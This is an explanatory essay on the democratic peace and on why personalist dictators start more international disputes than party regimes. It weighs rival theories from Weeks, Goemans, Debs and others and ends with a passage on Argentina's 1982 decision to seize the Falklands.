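The democratic peace has exceptions. In 1999 Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir, and the fighting near Kargil killed enough people to count as a war, although both countries had elected governments. Pakistan's army chief, Pervez Musharraf, was responsible for the operation, and the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, later denied having approved the full plan. Musharraf overthrew him that October. Pakistan was arguably a democracy in which elected leaders did not control the army. States that are only partly democratic have had many disputes with each other, so the strength of the democratic peace depends on how strictly researchers define democracy.

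The evidence that democracies start fewer conflicts overall is weaker, and it depends on which dictatorships they are compared with. *Strongmen and Straw Men* found machines no more belligerent than democracies, though Kim found a modest gap. Democracies look clearly more peaceful only next to unchecked rulers, especially bosses. Lists of wars between states also leave out most of the democracies' colonial wars. On the other hand, counting wars gives one that kills a thousand people the same weight as one that kills millions, and there is some evidence that democracies' wars have been less deadly.

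### Three rival explanations

Democracies may be at peace with each other because of something else they have in common.

Capitalism is one possible explanation for the peace between democracies. Governments whose economies depend on trade and foreign investment may find conquest unprofitable, and most rich market economies since 1945 have been democracies. Erik Gartzke tested this in 2007 by adding measures of open financial markets, economic development and shared interests to a model of disputes between states. With those measures included, it no longer made a significant difference whether both states were democracies. Critics replied that the result depended on how he had set up the model.

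Peceny and colleagues' model also partly controls for wealth. Two economically developed states had about a quarter lower odds of a dispute than other pairs, and the 70 per cent reduction for two democracies is the estimate after controlling for that. Wealth alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the peace, though this does not refute Gartzke, because development isn't the same as open markets. Mousseau (2002) takes a position in between, arguing that economic conditions limit where the democratic peace applies.

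American dominance might also explain the peace between democracies. After 1945 most democracies relied on American protection, and the United States could discourage its allies from fighting each other. An early version of this argument was that democracies kept the peace because they shared a Soviet enemy. In his review *Does Democracy Cause Peace?*, Ray judged that both statistical evidence and intuitive arguments cast doubt on that version. Another reason to doubt it is that, apart from the Kargil War, democracies have stayed at peace with each other since the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

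But American dominance outlasted the Cold War, so we can't use those years to test whether it was the cause. In 2015, Patrick McDonald compared earlier periods as well, in which different great powers had set the terms of international politics. He found that the link between democracy and peace varied a lot from one period to the next, and concluded that great powers had created both peace and similar governments among the states they led. Dafoe, Oneal and Russett reached nearly the opposite result in *The Democratic Peace*. After correcting earlier tests, they found that pairs of democracies became more peaceful as democracies became more common after 1816.

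The third candidate is settled borders. Douglas Gibler argues that neighbours with settled borders have less to fight over and less need for a large army, which makes it easier for democracy to take hold. If he is right, settled borders produce both the democracy and the peace. In 2007 he added signs of a stable border to a model of disputes since 1946 and found that joint democracy then made little difference. He inferred stability from indirect evidence such as terrain and colonial history, so some borders he counted as stable may not have been. The argument resembles Kim's account of juntas, in which a territorial threat produces both the military government and the fighting.

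All three explanations propose a third factor behind both democracy and peace. Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, asked how strong such a factor would have to be to explain the link between them. Statisticians used similar reasoning about smoking in the 1950s. Suppose that smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as other people, and that someone suggests a gene that causes both smoking and cancer. To explain the whole difference, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among other people, because even if only people with the gene got cancer, cancer could not be more unevenly spread than the gene.

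Imai and Lo calculated that a factor would have to be 47 times more common in pairs of democracies than in other pairs to explain away the peace between democracies. They describe the link between democracy and peace as at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer, and they think none of the rival factors scholars have proposed is strong enough to explain it. The peace is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, but their calculation doesn't show how democracy keeps the peace.

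### Peace between similar dictatorships

Peceny and colleagues looked for a similar peace among dictatorships. They found that no two personalist regimes and no two military regimes had gone to war with each other since 1945, but such pairs were no less likely to have militarized disputes than pairs of different types. Party regimes were the only type that had fought a war against its own kind, yet pairs of party regimes had fewer disputes than mixed pairs. Peceny and colleagues concluded that they had "no unambiguous evidence" of a dictatorial peace as robust as the democratic one.

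The absence of wars between personalist regimes could be due to chance. Suppose that pairs of personalist regimes made up 3 per cent of all the pairs with a realistic chance of fighting, and that 40 pairs went to war in the period. If personalist pairs were as likely to fight as the others, we'd expect 40 × 0.03 = 1.2 wars between them, and the probability of seeing none would be e^(−1.2), or about 30 per cent.

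The claim also depends on which rulers count as personalist. In 1977 Somalia under Mohamed Siad Barre invaded Ethiopia under Mengistu Haile Mariam, an officer who had taken full control that February after his rivals in the ruling committee were shot. This looks very much like a war between two personal rulers, so at least one of them must be in another category in the data.

Peceny and colleagues suggested that party regimes were peaceful toward each other because they shared an ideology, Marxism-Leninism. Li doubted this because the party regimes in their data included Mexico, Malaysia and Ivory Coast. The data also included Taiwan, whose nationalist party regime was a bitter enemy of Communist China. Li therefore divided the 42 party regimes into 24 that were communist or had a left-wing ruling party and 18 others, and ran the model again. The table converts the new coefficients into odds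 ratios relative to mixed pairs, in which the two regimes are of different types. A value below 1 means a dispute was less likely than in a mixed pair.

| Pair | Any dispute | Dispute involving force |
|---|---|---|
| Two democracies | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Two communist party regimes | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| One communist and one non-communist party regime | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Two non-communist party regimes | 0.27 | 0.32 |
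| Two military regimes | 0.67 (not significant) | 0.69 (not significant) |
| Two personalist regimes | 1.15 (not significant) | 1.13 (not significant) |

Pairs of communist regimes had the most disputes of the three party combinations, though they should have had the fewest if shared ideology kept the peace. Li concluded that party regimes have fewer disputes with each other but that ideology isn't the reason. Perry attributes this to institutions through which the elites of party regimes share power, an explanation closer to Weeks's.

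The figures for pairs that include a non-communist party regime come from very few events. Li counts five disputes between non-communist party regimes in 3,728 pair-years, a number that could easily have been two or ten by chance. Pairs of one communist and one non-communist regime had 26 disputes in 10,631 pair-years. Neither kind of pair had a war. Like the non-communist machines in Weeks's data, many of these states had little means or reason to fight.

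The wars between communist states are harder to explain away. At the end of 1978 Vietnam invaded Cambodia and overthrew the Khmer Rouge, who had been raiding Vietnamese border villages. China, the Khmer Rouge's main ally, invaded Vietnam a few weeks later to punish it. Weeks codes China after 1976 as a machine, and Vietnam's leadership was fairly collective too, so senior colleagues on both sides could object. The Soviet Union and China, both nuclear-armed, had fought over an island in a border river in 1969.

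Oren and Hays (1997) make a broader claim in their title, *Democracies May Rarely Fight One Another, but Developed Socialist States Rarely Fight at All*. If they are right, these states were more peaceful than democracies. But most of them belonged to the Soviet bloc and, like Hungary, could hardly have gone to war without Moscow's permission. The count also misses some attacks within the bloc. In August 1968 the Soviet Union and several allies invaded Czechoslovakia and ended its reforms, but the invasion isn't on the list of wars because the Czechoslovak army stayed in its barracks.

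Some researchers think that similarity between governments matters more than any particular type. When Peceny and colleagues sorted states only into democracies and non-democracies, two non-democracies were also less likely to have a dispute than a mixed pair. Suzanne Werner found in 2000, using disputes since 1816, that politically similar states had fewer disputes and that democracies did not account for the whole effect. Similar governments may have less reason to fear each other, since neither threatens to export a rival system. They may also be similar because the same great power put them in office, as McDonald argues about democracies.

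### Who starts the fights between different types

Peceny and colleagues also found that disputes were especially likely between a democracy and a personalist dictatorship. They thought this was because democracies challenged the dictators, but their data recorded only that a dispute had happened, not which side had started it.

Reiter and Stam (2003), in *Identifying the Culprit*, used directed pairs to find out which side started the disputes. They confirmed that pairs of a personalist regime and a democracy were unusually prone to conflict, and found that the personalist regimes were more likely to challenge the democracies than the reverse. Military and party regimes also started more disputes with democracies than democracies started with them. This is an important limit on the evidence that party regimes are cautious, because a party regime that seldom starts disputes with other dictatorships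 may still be more likely to challenge a democracy than the democracy is to challenge it.

In their reply, *Peaceful Parties and Puzzling Personalists*, Peceny and Beer (2003) accepted the method and applied it to pairs of dictatorships. They found that party regimes were significantly less likely than other states to start disputes with personalist regimes, while personalist regimes were somewhat more likely to start them with party regimes. Similarity between governments can't explain party regimes' restraint towards a different kind of regime, so the finding supports the view that something inside party regimes produces it.

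Schramm's *Why Democracies Fight Dictators* (2025) revives the idea that democracies do the attacking. It argues that conflict between democracies and personalist regimes was unusually frequent over the past century and that in most cases the democracy chose to use force. The University of Notre Dame's *Enemies and Institutions* (2020), an announcement of one of her earlier talks, reports that democracies were two to three times more likely to target countries under personalist rulers, while other dictatorships were no more likely to do so.

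If personalist rulers simply provoked everyone, other dictatorships should also target them more often. Peceny and Butler found that other dictatorships did start more disputes with personalist regimes, so the studies' findings conflict on the comparison that would show whether democracies are different.

They also disagree about who is the aggressor. Macdonald (2025) writes in *A new book asks*, a University of Toronto article about Schramm's book, that personalist regimes are not more likely to attack democracies, whereas Reiter and Stam found that they were. However, Reiter writes in his summary of the book that Schramm's tests on disputes, crises and wars demonstrate that liberal democracies are particularly likely to use force first against personalist dictatorships.

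Differences in coding may explain part of this. Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the United States attacked Iraq the following January. A researcher who treats the whole episode as one conflict would code Iraq as the initiator, while one who looks only at Iraq and the United States would code the United States, because it attacked first. If personalist rulers attack their neighbours and democracies then intervene, both studies' results could look right.

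Schramm's explanation is that people find it easier to blame an individual than an institution, and a personalist regime has one obvious person to blame. Leaders of liberal democracies also see themselves as opponents of dictators in the tradition of the Second World War, so they quickly see such a ruler as a threat and become angry with him. Anger makes people more willing to take risks, while fear makes them more cautious.

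Her cases are the Suez Crisis of 1956, when British and American leaders fixated on Nasser's character, and the Gulf War of 1991. Both also show the limits of the explanation. President Dwight Eisenhower opposed the British, French and Israeli attack on Egypt and forced Britain and France to withdraw. In 1991, Egypt and Syria, both dictatorships, sent troops to the coalition against Saddam.

### Voters who punish a leader for backing down

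Casey Crisman-Cox and Michael Gibilisco propose a reason other than anger for democracies to start conflicts. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), they model mathematically how two countries start and end disputes, and fit the model to conflicts among 125 countries between 1993 and 2007. Audience costs are the punishment a leader suffers at home for making a threat and then backing down. Caltech reports that these costs were highest in democracies with a free press. In the model, raising a country's audience costs generally made it more likely to start a conflict, partly because opponents are reluctant to confront a government that can't easily retreat.

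In the model, a leader who knows he won't be able to back down may instead avoid making a threat at all. When both countries have high audience costs, each leader knows that the other can't retreat, so they tend to avoid conflict, though any dispute between them is harder to end. This could produce something like a democratic peace even without shared values. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco found lower audience costs in democracies, such as South Korea, that face a rival threatening their existence, since voters there care more about survival than about saving face.

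Among dictatorships, audience costs were generally low, but they were higher where the law provided a way to remove the leader, as in China before it abolished presidential term limits in 2018. The model directly conflicts with Weeks's theory, in which an audience punishes leaders for bad wars, so removing the audience makes conflict more likely. In the model, the audience punishes leaders for retreating, so removing it should generally make a country less likely to start a conflict.

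Party elites could punish a leader for taking risks or for backing down. Khrushchev's colleagues held both his recklessness and his humiliating retreat in the Cuban missile crisis against him. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco infer audience costs from a model, not from observed punishments, and their data cover only 15 years, so their result is too weak to overturn the finding that bosses start more disputes than machines. But it suggests that an audience makes a leader cautious only when its members dislike war more than backing down.

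A study of right-wing populist leaders supports the same conclusion. Bolte, one of its five authors, reports that between 1886 and 2014, leaders who campaigned on national victimhood and revenge were more likely to start militarized disputes, but only in democracies where citizens and civic groups took an active part in politics. Populist dictators often talked just as aggressively without acting on it. In survey experiments in India and Japan, such rhetoric raised confidence in a leader among voters of all kinds, not just those on the right. The researchers argue that the groups a populist mobilizes in a democracy press him to keep his word, whereas a dictator can drop the subject.

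These disputes were not necessarily wars, and active democracies include the United States and other powerful countries, which have more chances to use force. Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that elections always restrain a leader.

### One dominant state among unlike ones

The findings about similar regimes would apply to only a small part of a dominant state's behaviour. Suppose China were still a party regime and gained a decisive lead in superintelligence. The only other communist party regimes are Vietnam, Laos and Cuba, if we class North Korea as personalist, as some researchers do. Even a generous list of party regimes would include only a small minority of the world's roughly 190 states. So the authoritarian peace, if it held perfectly, would leave out nearly all the states China could try to control.

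The findings about mixed pairs are more relevant, but they come from cases where the target could fight back or find allies. A personalist ruler who challenges a democracy has to consider its army and usually the American one as well. Audience costs also depend on resistance, because voters or party elites can punish a leader for backing down only if someone can make him back down.

Overwhelming power might even reduce the number of disputes. In Peceny and colleagues' model, two states have fewer disputes when the gap in power between them is greater, perhaps because the weaker state gives way before a dispute begins.

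A dominant state can also make other governments resemble its own. After the Allied victory in 1945, the Soviet Union installed communist party regimes across much of Eastern Europe, and the Western allies oversaw the creation of democracies in Japan and West Germany. A dictatorship that nobody could resist might replace governments in the same way. Researchers who later compared those countries would find similar regimes that never fought each other, but the regimes would be similar because of conquest.

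## Finding why unchecked rulers fight more

The comparisons so far indicate that bosses start more disputes than party leaders, but they don't show what about unchecked rule causes the difference. Scholars have proposed at least seven reasons, and several could be true at once.

Weeks's four parts of a decision for war give us a way to compare them. Written as a formula, they are:

value of war = p × B − (1 − p) × D − C

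Here p is the ruler's estimate of his chance of winning, B is what he would gain by winning compared with carrying on without force, D is what he would lose if defeated, and C is what he would lose from the fighting whoever won. He prefers war if the result is above zero. These gains and losses are the ruler's own and may differ a good deal from his country's. The numbers below are invented.

| Ruler | p | B | D | C | Value of war |
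|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious ruler | 0.5 | 40 | 40 | 10 | −10 |
| Expects to keep office after a defeat | 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 10 | +5 |
| Wants the prize more | 0.5 | 70 | 40 | 10 | +5 |
| Overrates his army | 0.7 | 40 | 40 | 10 | +6 |

The last three rulers all go to war, and an outsider who saw only the invasions couldn't tell their reasons apart. Goemans raised this problem in the roundtable by Reiter and colleagues. Weeks's theory assigns each type of regime its own combination of the four parts, so her case studies can't show which part makes machines more peaceful than juntas. Separating the reasons requires other evidence, such as which rulers lose wars and what happens to them afterwards.

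### Losing a war and keeping office

Weeks's main argument is that a dictator's willingness to risk defeat depends partly on who controls appointments and the police. If a politburo can meet without the leader's permission and count on the security forces to obey it, it can remove him after a disaster. Knowing this, he avoids wars he might lose. A ruler who picks the politburo himself and commands the secret police can expect to survive a defeat.

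If she is right, unchecked rulers should keep office more often after losing a war, and they should also lose more often, because they accept worse odds. In the table, the cautious ruler needs more than a 62.5 per cent chance of victory to choose war, while the ruler who expects to keep his office needs only 40 per cent.

Weeks found that only 12.5 per cent of personalist leaders (bosses and strongmen) who were defeated in a war lost office within two years. Leaders of juntas lost office after a defeat at roughly the same rate as leaders of machines and democracies. Bosses and strongmen were also significantly more likely to lose their wars, while machines won about as often as democracies.

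These results rest on few wars. The 12.5 per cent rate may come from only one or two leaders. If it was one leader out of eight, the true rate could be anywhere up to about half. Weeks counts only eight wars involving juntas, of which they lost three. Japan fought four of the eight. Weisiger pointed out that she codes Japan's war with China and its 1939 border war with the Soviet Union at Nomonhan as draws. If we count both as defeats, which he thought reasonable, juntas lost five of the eight wars and look no better than personalist rulers.

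A foreign enemy can remove a ruler even when nobody at home can. Idi Amin's army invaded Tanzania in 1978, and the following April Tanzanian troops and Ugandan exiles captured his capital and drove him from power. An unchecked ruler therefore still has reason to fear defeat, though perhaps less than a party leader does.

In *International Conflict and the Tenure of Leaders*, Chiozza and Goemans (2004) offer broader support for the idea that a leader's interests can differ from his country's. They found that war, although wasteful for states in the bargaining model, isn't necessarily wasteful for their leaders, and that political institutions strongly affect what leaders lose and gain from conflict. These findings fit Weeks's theory, but they also fit other accounts of how institutions matter.

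### What happens to a ruler who falls

Most research on leaders assumes that they choose policies to stay in office. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, adds that how a leader loses office significantly affects what happens to him afterwards. He may leave because of ill health, by regular means such as an election, or by irregular means such as a coup. When Khrushchev's colleagues removed him, they gave him a pension and a country house. Soldiers shot Nicolae Ceaușescu, the personal ruler of Romania, three days after he fled his capital in December 1989.

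Weeks's figure for removals doesn't measure how bad removal would be for the leader. Suppose a party leader has a 50 per cent chance of losing office after a defeat and would count that as a loss of 20, since he can expect a quiet retirement. His expected loss is 0.5 × 20 = 10. A personalist ruler has only a 12.5 per cent chance of losing office, but he expects to die if he does, which he counts as a loss of 100. His expected loss is 0.125 × 100 = 12.5, slightly more than the party leader's, even though he is a quarter as likely to lose office.

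In Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans's model, from *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010), a leader is less willing to make concessions the more a dispute's outcome affects his hold on power and the worse his fate would be if he lost power. Both conditions are common where rulers replace each other by force. Giving up land or prestige weakens such a ruler against his rivals at home, who may kill or jail him if they overthrow him.

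The earlier example of two states bargaining over land worth 100 shows how this can lead to war. The stronger state would accept any deal that gave it more than 50, and the weaker state any deal that left it more than 30. But if the weaker state's ruler expected his officers to overthrow and kill him for keeping less than 55, and thought he would be safer fighting, he would reject any deal that left him less than that. The two demands would then add up to more than 100, so no peaceful deal would be possible.

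Debs and Goemans's theory conflicts with the punishment account. Weeks sees the danger in rulers who don't expect anyone to remove them, whereas Debs and Goemans see it in rulers for whom removal would be a catastrophe. A credible promise of safe exile should therefore make a dictator easier to deal with if Debs and Goemans are right, but it would take away one more reason for caution if Weeks is right.

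Debs and Goemans report that their theory successfully predicts which dictatorships get involved in wars. They argue that it also explains the democratic peace, because democratic leaders usually live well after leaving office. But Kim finds that monarchies are peaceful and civilian bosses are belligerent, which is evidence against the theory.

In the roundtable, Goemans also gave figures on the fates of the 121 South American leaders who lost office between 1945 and 1982. About 60 per cent left in a regular way, and only about a tenth of those (roughly 7 of 73) went into exile. Another 38 per cent left irregularly, and 76 per cent of those (roughly 35 of 46) suffered exile, imprisonment or death, most often exile.

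Weeks replied that in Argentina and neighbouring countries with similar governments, colleagues who deposed the head of a junta usually didn't punish him severely. Both claims could be true, because Goemans's figures include elected presidents whom soldiers overthrew, and a junta has more reason to exile a popular politician than a fellow general.

The two theories may also apply to different stages of a conflict. A ruler who answers to no colleagues may start a dispute lightly, then refuse to back down because looking weak would invite a coup. The dispute data cover how disputes start, so they test Weeks's theory better than Debs and Goemans's.

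### The number of supporters a ruler needs

Selectorate theory, which Peceny and Butler used to explain their results, gives another reason why some rulers can survive a defeat. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues use the term "winning coalition" for the supporters a leader needs to stay in power.

Suppose a ruler can spend a million dollars a year on rewards, and that victory in a war would be worth $5 to each of his supporters in safety and national pride. If he needs 100 supporters, each receives $10,000, and none of them will give that up over $5. If he needs a million supporters, each receives $1, which is less than victory is worth to them. A leader who needs many supporters therefore chooses his wars carefully and spends heavily to win them, while one who needs few does better to keep the money for his supporters, even if this makes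 defeat more likely.

A small coalition can also make conquest more attractive. If an oilfield brings in a million dollars a year, an even split gives each member of a 100-person coalition $10,000, but each member of a million-person coalition only $1. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues therefore expect leaders with small coalitions to fight more for territory and wealth, and leaders with large coalitions to fight more over other countries' policies.

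Bueno de Mesquita and Randolph Siverson tested a related argument in *War and the Survival of Political Leaders* (1995), using wars from 1816 to 1975. They found that democratic leaders chose wars with a lower risk of defeat, as the theory implies. Long experience in office protected dictators from losing power more than it protected democratic leaders. But defeat and heavy losses made every kind of leader, including dictators, more likely to lose power.

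The theory has more trouble explaining why party regimes are cautious. Politburos have had at most a couple of dozen members, and a leader can replace them from among millions of party members. According to the theory, politburo members should therefore be especially loyal, because anyone who deserts the leader will probably lose his privileges for good. A party leader should then be about as reckless as a boss. Peceny and Butler avoid the problem by treating party regimes as having larger coalitions than personalist ones, but outsiders can't count a dictator's essential supporters, so it's easy to choose a number that fits the theory. Monarchies also seem to depend on small coalitions, yet they are peaceful.

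Supporters' ability to act together probably matters more than their number. Twenty politburo members who meet every week can agree to remove a leader, which twenty thousand officials can't do if they owe him their jobs and risk arrest for discussing him.

### The men who win absolute power

The reasons given so far concern a ruler's circumstances once he is in power, but Weeks also argues that the struggle for absolute power favours men willing to use violence. The struggle usually involves plots, purges and killings, and cautious men tend to stay out of it or lose. Saddam, for example, joined an attempt to assassinate Iraq's prime minister when he was 22. The winner has learned that violence works, and his ambitions often extend beyond his own country. He wants the gains from war more than others do, and he may also overrate his chance of getting them.

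Horowitz and Stam's data on leaders' backgrounds provide some support, since former rebels were among the leaders most likely to start disputes and wars. Rebels have already chosen violence to get what they wanted. But many of them came to power through revolutions, which can cause conflict in other ways, for instance by frightening neighbouring governments into intervening.

Another way to test the idea is to compare founders with heirs. A dictator who inherits absolute power from his father has no more checks on him than the founder had, but he didn't have to fight his way up. If selection is the main reason unchecked rulers fight more, heirs should be more cautious than founders.

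Individual cases give mixed evidence. Hafez al-Assad, who took power in Syria in a coup, attacked Israel in 1973 and sent his army into Lebanon in 1976. His son Bashar, an eye doctor who succeeded him in 2000, started no comparable conflict with a neighbour, though Syria was weaker by then. Kim Jong Un, who inherited power in North Korea in 2011, has fired missiles over Japan and sent troops to fight for Russia against Ukraine. A proper test would have to cover every heir and account for each country's strength.

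The theory also applies less well to rulers who gain power gradually, since an official who has spent 30 years being promoted by a party or a president has usually succeeded by being careful.

### Officers' beliefs about force

Weeks also thinks that officers tend to be more pessimistic than civilians about diplomacy and more preoccupied with the advantages of striking first. The armed forces can gain from arms build-ups and war. In a junta, the leader shares these views with the colleagues who could remove him, so they are less likely to stop him.

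This could explain why strongmen and juntas start more disputes than machines, but it can't explain why bosses do, because bosses and their supporters are mostly civilians. So it could add to the account of unchecked rulers but can't replace it.

Horowitz and Stam found that leaders with military service but no combat experience were more likely to start conflicts than those who had seen combat. This complicates the argument that military training teaches men to trust force, since officers who had been in combat should then be at least as ready to use it. Perhaps training makes men confident in force, and combat teaches them what can go wrong. If so, the danger would come mainly from generals who had never fought a war, like many of the officers who seized power in Latin America.

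Evidence from the United States also counts against a simple link between military experience and starting wars. In *Choosing Your Battles* (2004), Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi found that the country was less likely to start disputes when more of its political leaders were veterans, although it used more force once a dispute had begun. This finding may not apply to generals who rule a dictatorship, because they don't answer to voters.

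Kim's results are the most relevant because they cover dictatorships. They also count against the argument, since juntas and strongmen stood out only in disputes over territory. Officers' beliefs are therefore one of the weaker explanations.

### Reports that a ruler wants to hear

In *"Yes Men" and the Likelihood of Foreign Policy Mistakes Across Dictatorships* (2009), Erica Frantz and Natasha Ezrow attribute unchecked rulers' mistakes to the advice the rulers get. Officials in a personalist regime depend on the ruler for their posts and sometimes their lives, so they have strong reasons to agree with him. Senior figures in party and military regimes more often have some standing of their own. They can more safely tell a leader that his plan won't work, so he makes fewer mistakes.

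The effect can be large. Suppose the cautious ruler's real chance of victory is 40 per cent, but his generals tell him it is 70 per cent. He thinks war is worth +6 to him and attacks. Its real value is 0.4 × 40 − 0.6 × 40 − 10 = −18, so he would not have attacked if his generals had told him the true odds.

A ruler's efforts to prevent a coup make this worse. In the roundtable by Reiter and colleagues, Downes summarized research on how rulers replace competent officers with loyal ones, create several armed forces that watch each other, stop neighbouring units from communicating, and allow little realistic training. Each of these measures makes a coup harder and the army worse at fighting. A ruler who understood the damage would start fewer wars, yet bosses and strongmen start more disputes and lose more of their wars.

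Goemans thought the other side could also have bad information. If a dictator decides alone, only a handful of people know what he wants and how far he will go, and a foreign government may not find out until he attacks. This would help explain why the two sides fail to reach a deal that both would have preferred to war.

Flattery doesn't always favour war, though. If a ruler wants peace, his yes-men will tell him that peace is wise. Bad information therefore mostly strengthens whatever a ruler already wants, so explaining why unchecked rulers so often choose war also requires another reason, such as ambition. Reports on the ruler's own army are an exception, because the people who write them are usually responsible for its condition and have a reason to exaggerate its strength whatever he wants.

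Rulers without absolute power can also be badly informed. Risa Brooks, whose research Downes drew on, argues that states judge their situation worst when civilian and military leaders share power and want very different things, because each side hides information from the other. In the roundtable, Weeks called this an excellent point that her book hadn't considered.

Bad information and safety from punishment would both lead to many defeats, so we can't tell from the high rate of defeats which explanation is better. A badly informed ruler thinks his odds are good, while a ruler who fears no punishment knowingly accepts poor odds. To decide between the explanations, we need evidence of what rulers expected when they chose war.

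### Wars to escape trouble at home

Diversion is probably the most familiar explanation for dictators' wars. A ruler who faces protests or an economic crisis starts a quarrel abroad, the public or the army rallies to him, and he stays in power.

In Goemans and Giacomo Chiozza's version, fighting can be a rational gamble even if the ruler expects his audience to punish a defeat. Suppose a leader has a 60 per cent chance of losing office this year if he stays at peace, and an even chance of winning a war. Victory would cut his risk of losing office to 10 per cent, and defeat would raise it to 90 per cent. If he fights, his overall risk is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 90 = 50 per cent, which is lower than the 60 per cent he faces at peace. With the same odds in war, a leader whose peacetime risk was only 20 per cent would raise it to 50 per cent by fighting.

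The gamble makes sense because there is a limit to how much anyone can punish a leader. If he already expects to lose his office, his freedom and his life, losing a war adds little to his punishment. An audience that can punish a leader might therefore push him into a war that he would otherwise never have chosen.

This makes diversion a poor explanation of why unchecked rulers start more disputes than party leaders. Leaders have the most reason to gamble when others can easily remove them, and firmly established personalist rulers are hard to remove. Diversion explains the behavior of generals with a weak hold on power much better, which is how Lai and Slater used it.

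The evidence for diversion is also thin. In *The Limits of Diversion* (2010), M. Taylor Fravel examined two cases that should fit the theory well, Argentina's seizure of the Falklands and Turkey's 1974 invasion of Cyprus, and found little support for it in either. His earlier research on China suggests that trouble at home can have the opposite effect. China has been in 23 territorial disputes since 1949 and offered compromises in 17 of them. It usually did so when its leaders faced threats at home, such as the 1959 revolt in Tibet, because they wanted their neighbours' help or at least quiet borders.

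### Fear, desire and judgement

Weeks's reply to Goemans gives a way to sort all seven reasons. She argued that states have less room for a peaceful deal when a leader is relatively immune to the costs of fighting or losing, when he gains privately from war, or when he misjudges his chance of winning. In the formula, these are a low D or C, a high B, and a wrong estimate of p.

Some reasons belong under more than one heading. Small coalitions protect a ruler from the consequences of defeat and also make plunder more valuable to his supporters. Debs and Goemans's reason is the hardest to place, because the ruler they describe is more afraid than other leaders. It belongs mainly under desire for gains, since holding on to land or winning a war keeps him alive. Diversion also raises the gains from victory, but the gains are at home, so a ruler with this motive may not care much about the territory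 itself.

The last column gives a judgement of how well the evidence supports each reason as an explanation of why unchecked rulers in particular start more conflicts.

| Reason | Lowers fear of defeat | Raises desire for gains | Distorts judgement | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can punish the ruler for losing | Mainly | No | No | Moderate, but from few defeats |
| Losing office would mean prison or death | Partly, if he expects to fall anyway | Mainly | No | Mixed |
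| He needs few supporters | Mainly | Partly | No | Weak for party regimes and monarchies |
| Violent struggles select ambitious men | No | Mainly | Partly | Moderate |
| Officers trust force | No | Partly | Mainly | Weak, and doesn't apply to bosses |
| Subordinates hide bad news | No | No | Mainly | Moderate, but hard to separate from lack of punishment |
| War distracts from trouble at home | Partly, if he expects to fall anyway | Mainly | No | Weak |

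## Checking the reasons against four decisions for war

Each of the seven reasons implies something about what a ruler thought when he chose war. Recordings, memoirs, captured plans and interviews sometimes reveal those thoughts, but statistics on disputes can't.

Four decisions for war have left useful evidence of this kind. A junta seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, a boss invaded Kuwait in 1990, a party leadership invaded Cambodia in 1978, and a personalist ruler invaded Ukraine in 2022. For each, we need to know who took part in the decision, who could have stopped it, what resistance the leader expected from abroad, what information reached him, and what happened to him afterwards.

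### Argentina, 1982

Argentina's junta had three members: General Galtieri, who commanded the army and was also president, Admiral Jorge Anaya of the navy and Brigadier Basilio Lami Dozo of the air force. In January 1982 they decided to take the Falklands, which Britain had held since 1833 and Argentina claimed, and their troops landed on 2 April. The other two commanders could have stopped Galtieri, since the officers had removed his predecessor, Roberto Viola, only weeks before the decision. Neither tried, and Anaya had been pressing for the invasion.

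In the roundtable by Reiter and colleagues, Goemans argued that Galtieri went to war because he feared Anaya. According to histories that Goemans cites, Anaya had backed Galtieri's rise to the presidency on condition that he act on the islands. Goemans thought it plausible that Galtieri expected Anaya to overthrow him if he delayed, and expected exile or prison to follow. In this account the war was still a diversion, but Galtieri was trying to satisfy a fellow officer, not to distract the public.

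Weeks replied that this fear fits her own theory, because Anaya belonged to the audience that could remove Galtieri. She and Goemans disagree mainly about why the officers wanted war. Goemans describes the war as a desperate gamble by Galtieri, who feared severe punishment. Weeks thinks the commanders believed that diplomacy was useless and that the armed forces would gain from a war. She points out that members of the junta had favoured seizing the islands before they came to power, so fear of one another can't have given them the idea. Goemans also doesn't explain Anaya's own enthusiasm, which Weeks attributes largely to his naval background.

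Weeks has the stronger case on punishment. The officers who removed Viola did not jail or exile him. Galtieri did go to prison, but only after democracy returned, and Weeks notes that his sentence was for invading the Falklands, not for leaving them alone. But Goemans is right that an audience can push a leader into war and keep him in it. Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, tried to arrange a withdrawal that April. By Haig's account, Galtieri told him he would not last a week if he pulled out.

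Schenoni, Braniff and Battaglino (2022) studied interviews, kept secret by Argentina for decades, with senior officials involved in the decision. They conclude that the interviews cast doubt on the more familiar story that the junta wanted to distract Argentines from an economic crisis, and also on the idea that it simply miscalculated. Police broke up a large trade union demonstration in Buenos Aires on 30 March, three days before the landing, but that protest can't have caused the decision because the junta had made it in January.

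Their alternative combines Argentina's long-term decline in power with prospect theory, which holds that people tend to take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. For example, someone who prefers a certain $50 to an even chance of $100 may still accept an even chance of losing $100 to avoid a certain loss of $50. Officers who thought Argentina was losing its chance of ever getting the islands might therefore have taken a risk they would otherwise have refused. This explanation doesn't depend on the type of regime, since civilians dislike losses too.

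The timing is hard to explain as the result of careful calculation. Arquilla and Rasmussen, in *The Origins of the South Atlantic War* (2001), point out that Britain had announced large cuts to its forces for later in 1982. Argentina's chances would probably have improved if it had waited. In March, however, a confrontation began over Argentine scrap-metal workers who had landed on South Georgia, another British island. The junta feared that Britain would reinforce the area, so it brought the invasion forward.

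*The Falklands War* (McClure 2004) notes that the junta did not expect Britain to launch a full-scale counter-invasion. Weisiger argued in the roundtable that this expectation was reasonable and that the junta could hope Britain would accept a bloodless seizure. In secret talks, Britain had said that it would give up the islands if their inhabitants agreed, and it had shown frustration when they refused. To retake the islands, Britain would have to land troops thousands of miles from home without a local base.

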